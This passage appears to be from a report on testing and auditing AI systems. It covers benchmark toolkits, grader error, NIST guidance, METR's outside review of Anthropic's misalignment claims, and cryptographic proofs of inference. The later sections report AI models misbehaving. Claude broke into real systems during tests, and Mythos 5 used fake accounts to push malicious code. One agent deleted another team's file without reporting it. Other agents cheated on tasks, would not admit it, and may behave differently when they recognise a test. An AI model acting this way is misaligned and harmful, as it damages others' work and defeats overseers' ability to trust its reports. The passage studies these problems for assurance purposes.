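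| Monotonicity checks | Whether related forecasts are consistent with each other | 0.78 |
| Self-check consistency | Whether the model contradicts itself | 0.87 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 for privacy and data governance, 0.71 for transparency, 0.68 for fairness and 0.98 for societal well-being. The average across the five scored principles is 0.84. The sixth principle, human oversight, has no score because the researchers found that it sets no technical requirement for the model itself.

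### What the average hides

The researchers use simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. But equal weighting is also a choice, and it lets good results elsewhere offset a dangerous weakness. If every cyberattack on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded, its overall score would have fallen only from 0.84 to 0.76, still higher than the scores of seven other models.

The privacy score is also a weak measure of privacy. The benchmarks check whether a model can reproduce selected personal details and passages from copyrighted books. Without the training data, the researchers had to guess which details and books to try, and all 12 models scored 0.99 or 1.00. Guldimann and colleagues call these benchmarks largely ineffective, but the result still makes up a fifth of the overall score.

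Missing results can distort comparisons too. For robustness, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 0.81, but the researchers could run only two of the five benchmarks on Claude. On those two, the models are almost level, averaging 0.83 and 0.82. The overall score also depends on the order of averaging. GPT-4 Turbo gets 0.84 if the researchers first group the technical requirements by principle, but 0.81 if they average them all directly.

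COMPL-AI states that it is not an official audit tool and that its scores cannot be turned into verdicts on compliance until standards exist. It tests only the model, not the rest of the system built around it.

*COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, has changed a lot since 2024. According to its code repository, the developers have replaced some benchmarks with harder ones and rebuilt the software, and scores from the old and new versions are not comparable even for the same benchmark. In March 2026 the repository listed ten contributors and no numbered releases. To identify the test, an audit report would therefore need to give the exact version of the code, for example by its cryptographic hash, and not just state "tested with COMPL-AI".

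### Process checks and technical tests in Singapore

Singapore's AI Verify combines questions about the organisation with tests of the product. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it as a pilot in 2022, and more than 50 companies took part, including IBM, Dell and Hitachi. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now maintains it.

The AI Verify framework covers 11 principles. For each, the company answers process checks and provides documents as evidence. For fairness, explainability and robustness, it can also run technical tests on its model. The maker of the hiring software, for instance, would document who chose the measure of fairness and why, and the toolkit would calculate that measure for men and women. The documents and the tests are useful together because each covers a weakness of the other. But the company runs the toolkit itself,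 and AI Verify does not set a pass mark.

The original technical tests suit models that sort cases or predict numbers. In 2024, the foundation released Project Moonshot, which tests language models with benchmarks and red teaming. IMDA's later *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of guidelines on what to test in applications built on such models, covers inaccurate output, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. IMDA is adding the recommended tests to Moonshot in stages so that companies can run them without writing their own code.

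### Seventeen applications and their testers

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how such testing works in practice. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the pilot's rules. Each application had to use at least one generative model and be in use or about to go into use. An outside company had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it.

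The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve applications served the organisations' own staff and five served outsiders. Their tasks included summarising documents, answering questions, extracting data and writing code.

The participants found it easy to run tests and calculate numbers, but hard to decide which tests to run and how to interpret the results. Most wanted to know whether their application was accurate and robust, whether it followed their industry's rules, and whether it produced harmful content. The right measure depended on the use. For example, a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts in a patient summary than a company can in an internal helpdesk.

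Public benchmarks were little help, except for checking that applications used by people outside the organisation did not produce harmful content. Nobody had a suitable dataset, so people and AI models had to write realistic, hostile and unusual test cases. Some testers also simulated whole conversations.

The AI Verify Foundation also advises testers to examine the steps inside an application. Suppose a bank's chatbot searches the bank's documents and then writes an answer from what it finds. If it quotes last year's fee, an outsider who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the search returned an old document or the model misread a current one.

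The participants relied mainly on human reviewers and other AI models to judge the outputs. They concluded that human review alone would be too slow at scale, but that AI graders need careful design and regular comparison with human judgements.

These lessons from real products are credible, but they do not show how well such products work, because the organisations chose which risks to test and the summary of the results describes methods rather than failure rates. The participants also called for an accreditation scheme to build confidence in the testing market. Such a scheme would benefit the testing firms among them.

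### How a test in Inspect works

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, has no list of legal duties. It is a general framework for building tests of AI models, and the current COMPL-AI runs on it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, each test has three parts:

- The dataset is usually a table of inputs and targets. In one of the institute's examples, the input is a question about how to store passwords securely, and the target names strong hashing algorithms.
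- The solver produces the answer. It can be a single request to the model or an agent that works through a task with several tools.
- The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by matching text or by asking a model to judge.

To test the hiring software, a tester could put 300 applications in the dataset with the recruiters' judgements as targets, use the software as the solver, and have the scorer count how often its output differs from the recruiters' judgements.

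Inspect also logs every run, recording the model, the settings, each input and output, and each score, so a second person can check individual answers instead of trusting the total. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* describes a function for correcting scores that keeps the original value and records who changed it and why. This protects well against honest confusion, but anyone who has the file can also rewrite it without using this function. As with the bank's log, an auditor therefore needs a hash stored elsewhere at the time of the run. The institute also warns users to retry only logs they trust, because a retry can run code that the log names. An auditor repeating a provider's test should therefore do so on an isolated computer.

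The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, another evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments' institutions also use it. A separate collection, Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*, reached version 0.30.0 in November 2026 and offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

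The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists version 0.3.287, from 31 October, as the eleventh release that month. Some of the changes affect scores. One fixed two scorers that gave full marks whenever the target was empty after clean-up, and another restored the intended order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that results may change. Two testers running the same benchmark on the same model can therefore get different scores if they installed Inspect three weeks apart.

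### Does a benchmark measure what its name promises?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. COMPL-AI's "interpretability" label can mislead, because the score comes from benchmarks that compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. Such a comparison is useful, but the Act requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output, and a well-calibrated model can still give answers that nobody can explain.

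The robustness benchmarks have a similar problem. Mistral-7B, a small model, averaged 0.53 across the five benchmarks, which doesn't reflect either its 0.98 on MMLU robustness or its 0.12 on the IMDB contrast set. Both scores can be correct, because the first benchmark makes changes that a model should ignore and the second makes changes that it should notice. A model that tends to overlook details can do well on the first and badly on the second.

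Such problems are widespread. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure broad qualities, such as reasoning or safety, without an agreed definition, and only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. The paper recommends that designers first define the quality they want to measure and then justify why their tasks represent it. To test the "robustness" of a hiring system, for example, designers would first decide which changes to a CV should affect the recommendation, such as a lost licence, and which should not, such as a new font.

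### Leaked questions and changed wording

A benchmark can stop being valid once its questions become public, because language models learn from huge amounts of internet text that may include the questions and answers. This problem is called contamination. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of those in a benchmark. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, and no one can tell from the score alone that memorisation raised it.

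COMPL-AI's developers list contamination among their reasons for replacing benchmarks. But new questions help only for a while. The updated suite includes problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, which may be in the training data of any model trained since then.

Secret questions are a stronger defence. In 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes. A tester who sends them to a model hosted by the provider also reveals them to the provider, so they stay secret only if the provider agrees not to keep them or the tester uses new ones each time.

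A model's score also depends on how the prompt is written. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changes in formatting alone, such as spacing and punctuation, could move one model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. Results for other models and tasks are much steadier. In COMPL-AI's quiz with misspelt and reworded questions, all 11 models with a result scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for robustness. But even a small effect matters near a pass mark. If the pass mark is 90% and a model scores between 86% and 91% across ten wordings, the provider can pass by publishing only the result from the best wording. A tester can prevent this by fixing the wordings in advance and reporting the whole range of scores.

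How a tool reads the answer can have the same effect. For multiple-choice questions, the old COMPL-AI used the probabilities the model assigned to the options, while the new one uses the answer the model writes. A model might assign the highest probability to option B but choose C after writing out its reasoning.

### When an AI model marks the answers

Many outputs can't be checked against a fixed answer, so testers use another AI model to grade them. The grader also makes mistakes. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that a strong model agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. They also found that graders can favour longer answers or answers in a certain position, and may favour their own. In one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another model, so an auditor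 should check which model did the grading.

When failures are rare, even a fairly good grader can badly misestimate the failure rate. Suppose the hiring software now writes a summary of each application, and a summary fails if it contains a qualification the applicant does not have. The grader flags 80% of the faulty summaries and 5% of the sound ones. The table shows its results for 1,000 summaries from each of two products.

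| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 4% |
| Faulty summaries flagged | 16 of 20 | 32 of 40 |
| Sound summaries flagged | 49 of 980 | 48 of 960 |
| Measured failure rate | 6.5% | 8.0% |

The measured failure rate for product A is more than three times its true rate. Product B fails twice as often as A, but its measured rate is only about a quarter higher. If the pass mark were 5%, both products would fail the test even though their true rates meet it. A lenient grader can instead pass a product that should fail. If the grader missed half of all failures and raised no false alarms, a product with a true failure rate of 8% would be measured at 4% and pass.

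A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. Let *t* be the true failure rate, *m* the measured rate, *s* the share of faulty outputs that the grader catches and *f* the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

*m* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*), so *t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For product A, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%, the correct figure. But the result depends heavily on *f*. An estimate of 4% for *f* gives a corrected rate of 3.3%, and an estimate of 6% gives 0.7%. To estimate *f* to within a percentage point, people have to grade around 2,000 sound summaries themselves, which is the work the automatic grader was meant to replace.

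Using the grader to select summaries for human review takes less work. For product A, recruiters could check all 65 flagged summaries, find the 16 that are really faulty, and then read a random 300 of the 935 unflagged ones. If they find one more failure in that sample, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of the unflagged summaries is about 1.6%, or 15 failures. The true failure rate of all 1,000 summaries is then probably between 1.7% and 3.1%. This takes 365 human judgements instead of 1,000, and the result no longer depends on the grader's error rates.

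### What NIST recommends

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the recommended practices into three stages: define the objective and choose benchmarks, implement and run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. Defining the objective first helps testers rule out unsuitable benchmarks. For example, a general-knowledge quiz cannot show whether the summaries contain invented qualifications. NIST says automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose but are useful when time, expertise or money is short.

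NIST's AI 800-3 covers statistical uncertainty in benchmark scores. One of its example benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, has only 198 questions, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and two models scoring 85% and 88% may be equally good. NIST analysed the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks using a statistical model that can account for differences between questions. It found that in many cases this method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

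Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an average score can hide how reliable an AI agent is. An agent with an 80% success rate might always complete the same 80% of tasks, or it might fail at any task one time in five. The first is much easier to use safely. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups commenting on the same draft welcomed the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, but wanted NIST to strengthen and expand it.

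In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best practices for running tests. The document does not cover how to interpret the results (NAAIMES, 2026), which is the part that participants in Singapore's pilot found hard.

### Is an imperfect test better than none?

The developers of shared tests argue that having none would be worse, because each provider would choose its own test and nobody could compare the results. Publishing a test also lets others see and fix its faults, such as those revealed by COMPL-AI's near-perfect privacy scores. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, points out that management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 do not specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable. Its answer is a new assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm among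 others. Guldimann and colleagues hope that their translation of the Act can serve as a starting point for official standards.

Critics fear that people will read too much into benchmark scores. In 2021, Raji and colleagues argued that benchmarks presented as tests of general ability cover only a narrow and partly arbitrary set of tasks. The risk of misreading is greater when a benchmark is based on a law. "0.84 on the AI Act" sounds like a near pass, but the Act has no such scale. New York's bias audits show that this fear is realistic. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' sex or race was unknown.

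The developers make the better case when they defend the toolkits for finding faults and comparing models, because a low score on a relevant benchmark is a good reason to look closer even if the benchmark is flawed. The critics are right that a high score is poor grounds for certification, since it may reflect a weak benchmark, leaked questions or a lenient grader. An overall score makes these problems harder to notice. Toolkits could reduce the risk by publishing only the separate results and by marking a requirement as "not tested" when no adequate benchmark exists. An employer choosing between the two summary writers would find each product's failure rate on the employer's own applications, with the range of uncertainty, far more useful than its average score across the AI Act's requirements.

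## Outside review of the most capable AI models

A toolkit can count how often a model fails a test, but the developers of the most capable models also make broader claims that no benchmark can settle. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said publicly that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions was low. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed that claim in October and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it weak.

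### The claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model it had not released. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, which means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model that writes code for Anthropic might, for instance, weaken the software that monitors it. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

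Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. The table shows the most important ones, with the evidence an outsider would need to check each.

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| The models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Hard tests in which the models do their best |
| The misalignment Anthropic knows about will do little harm | Records of misbehaviour in tests and daily use |
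| Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing is very unlikely | Details of the training, and access to the model's internal activity |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, and somewhat likely to if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive | Harmful actions that the monitoring caught, and ones it missed |

For the third claim, Anthropic combines four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are supposed to support "very unlikely". That works if they fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss one misaligned model in four will both miss only one in 16 if their failures are independent, but still one in four if they miss the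 same models because those models behave well whenever they recognise a test.

### METR's verdict

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as "relatively lightweight". METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the argument and evidence but did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

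METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

A verdict based on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 before its release, mostly through an API (a connection for sending queries), on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and the tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. Partly because of additional information from Anthropic, METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate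 research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and the wording of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

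### What readers cannot check

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, although they did not overturn the overall verdict. Readers can follow Anthropic's argument in the public report and METR's objections to it, but they cannot see how serious or typical the withheld examples were, or whether another evaluator would have interpreted them the same way.

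Careful wording in another part of the same report obscured Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the speed-up as considerable but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, but the public description would also fit a factor of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

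An outside review can also turn up facts that the company has missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while collecting material to share with METR, staff noticed a set of transcripts the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

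### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argued against query-only audits in 2024. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which inputs are likely to cause a failure, and can train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability it seems to lack returns quickly. The auditor can also use documents about the model's training to decide where to look.

An experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) supports this argument, though the sample was small, with one model and four teams. The researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden objective and asked the teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not.

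Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and training details could help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions information that malicious actors could use. These concerns justify restricting what evaluators may copy or publish, but are a weaker reason to deny them access. Casper and colleagues suggested secure rooms at the company, controlled software interfaces and legal duties of confidentiality. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

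Companies have tried several arrangements since. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. For a review published the following March, METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governments can get privileged access too. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which shows what the models can do if someone gets past them.

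In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But it can demand that they remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR published the first results three weeks later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares that assessment with the October review.

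| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report | Private report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto or redact it | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What readers learn about removals | That there were none | Which important evidence is missing, in general terms |

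With deeper access, METR could make a better-informed judgement, but the public could see less of the evidence behind it. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say when they depended on removed material. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same access could reach a different conclusion, and people without that access could not tell which was right.

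### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce that risk. The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests.

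A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for example after a public call open for 20 working days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it allows a model to go without outside evaluation because of that shortage.

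The Code covers tests of the model, which is narrower than an audit of whether the developer keeps its safety promises. It sets no common pass mark. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so no standard that would give their developers a presumption of conformity exists or is in preparation. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

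California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar, and neither law requires an outside audit. Three proposals in the US Congress would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

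Most of the access described above therefore depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic says that it and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but a pledge does not give evaluators a right to access the models.

### A test that needs no permission

Some evaluators avoid the problem by testing models that anyone can use. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

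Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The large differences are informative because every model faced the same tasks and no developer could edit the results. Small differences are less reliable, since a model that cheated once in 125 independent runs, five for each of 25 scenarios, would have a rate of 0.8% but a 95% confidence interval extending to 4.4%. Scenarios with several variants have more runs, but the extra runs tend to give similar results and so add less information than new scenarios would. An average of 4% can also come from a single scenario in which a model always cheats, and a company that wants to use the model needs to know which one.

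Testers also have to recognise cheating. To measure it in its own tests, the British AI Security Institute used a language model to read the transcripts, and it treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. NIST similarly warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable substitute. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British institute found cheating in all five models it tested, and that most would not admit it when asked.

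Employers can use Gray Swan's tracker to see which agent is less likely to cut corners on tasks like these, but the test items are private, so outsiders cannot check their quality. The tracker also cannot show whether a developer's monitoring works, and it could not have covered Model 2, which nobody outside Anthropic could buy. METR can consider both, but its October review concerned one company and gave no rate that readers could compare with a competitor's.

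### When a model recognises the test

All this evidence is weaker if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without misbehaving. If it behaves the same way in normal use, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour there is below 0.1%. But if it recognised 99% of the tests and behaved well in those because it recognised them, only the other 30 are evidence about normal use, and they show with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 10%. Adding more tests of the same kind helps very little, and testers usually do not know what share the model recognised.

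Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that such awareness may be more common than it believes. In March 2026, this was METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, because awareness could weaken the company's tests for misalignment.

Even experts with good access to a model can disagree about why its successors behave differently. During a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about the reason. The cause could be better training, or the newer models could have detected that they were being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may disappear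 if it depended on detecting the evaluation.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the four break-ins that Anthropic examined, the test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the internet. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely. More realistic tests reduce both problems. Records of ordinary use are better still because they show what the model did outside tests, but outsiders can see them only if the developer agrees.

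### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR relies mainly on donations, but it says AI companies have also given it access to their models and tokens (an allowance for running them). An evaluator that publishes a harsh verdict might lose both. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw.

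METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that it is willing to publish unwelcome findings and does not merely endorse the company, but it still lacks a regulator's authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic invited METR and controls what it can see. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves METR dependent on Anthropic for access.

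Gray Swan depends less on the developers' permission, but it sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. It publishes an independence policy with the tracker. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests all matter. Repeatable tests would also make independence less important, because a second evaluator could check the first one's result.

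Accreditation could address some of these weaknesses. Companies also pay the accounting firms that audit them, but in the United States, firms that audit listed companies must register with a public oversight board, which inspects their work and can bar them. AI evaluators have no equivalent. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests four levels of assurance, so that readers would know how much access and checking a verdict was based on. METR's October review would rank low on such a scale, since METR saw only a report.

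An accrediting body would also need to measure evaluators' skill. It can easily check their qualifications and finances, but a well-qualified, independent evaluator can still miss a dangerous model. Building on the experiment with the hidden objective, the accrediting body could give each evaluator several models, some with planted flaws, and publish how many flaws each evaluator found and how many false alarms it raised.

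## Cryptographic and hardware proofs that a test was really run

Suppose the maker of the hiring software reports that version 4.2 wrongly rejected none of 300 qualified applicants. Readers have to trust that the company ran the test, that it tested version 4.2 and that employers are using the same version. A hash-chained log can show that nobody has since changed the report, but not that the report was true. More outside testing doesn't settle the question either. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red teaming cannot establish whether customers are reaching the model they expect.

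*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company could train a fair but less accurate model, publish its fairness results and then sell a more accurate, less fair one, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran cleanly only in emissions tests. The paper proposes a cryptographic proof as the remedy. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the test in a sealed-off part of a computer, whose hardware signs a record of what it ran.

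### Proving a result without showing the weights

The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes its model's weights without revealing them. In the simplest version, this is a hash of the weights *W*, written *C* = H(*W*). The company cannot later claim that *C* stood for a different model.

A zero-knowledge proof then convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is that the company knows weights *W* for which

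H(*W*) = *C* and *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *W*) = *y*<sub>*i*</sub> for every test application *i*

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the application, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> the recommendation and *f* the model's calculation. An audit could go as follows:

1. The company translates the model's calculation into a list of simple arithmetic steps and publishes *C*. The translation also produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
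2. The auditor sends 300 applications.
3. The company runs the software and records 300 recommendations.
4. For each recommendation, it computes a proof, with the weights as a secret input.
5. The auditor checks the proofs with the small key, confirms that they all refer to *C*, and counts the wrongful rejections.

The order of the first two steps matters because once the company has published *C*, it can no longer train that model on the test applications. It could still train the next version on them, so the auditor needs new applications for every audit.

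South and colleagues also describe a proof that combines the 300 results and reveals only the error rate. This stops a competitor from using the individual recommendations to train a copy of the model.

### Why a false proof fails

The proofs rely on a property of polynomials, which are expressions such as *t*<sup>2</sup> + 3*t* + 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. For example, *t*<sup>2</sup> + 3*t* + 2 and *t*<sup>2</sup> + 5*t* − 4 are equal only at *t* = 3.

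The proof system turns the company's record of the calculation into polynomials that match only if every step is correct. The company must commit to the record before it learns the random point at which the polynomials have to agree. With two billion possible points, a company that tried to cheat with the pair above would have a one in two billion chance of succeeding. In practice, a hash of the commitment supplies the random point, so no auditor has to be online.

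Real calculations need much larger polynomials, so the systems compensate by choosing from far more points. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the chance of error in a recent system at about 1 in 10<sup>31</sup>.

The auditor sees the polynomials' values at only a few points, and a zero-knowledge system masks even those values with random numbers. Solberg's system omits this masking, so secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

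### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

In 2024, these proofs were far too slow for a commercial language model. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, although checking the proof took less than three seconds.

Progress since then has been fast. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a model with committed weights reaches a claimed score on test text that an auditor chose. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a response came from a committed model. The reported speeds in the table are only roughly comparable because the hardware and text lengths differ.

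| System | Parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL toolkit (2024) | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

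FlashProve handles 1.6 million times as many parameters as the 2024 model, on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. But by default each proof checks only the one token that follows the text. That would be enough for a recommendation of "interview" or "reject", but not for a written assessment of the applicant. An optional mode checks every token of an answer against a looser criterion.

Proofs also remain slower and more expensive than ordinary use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal system takes to read the same text. Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A company could more easily afford proofs for a test of 300 applications than for every applicant.

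One way to reduce the computing power needed is to prove only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run.

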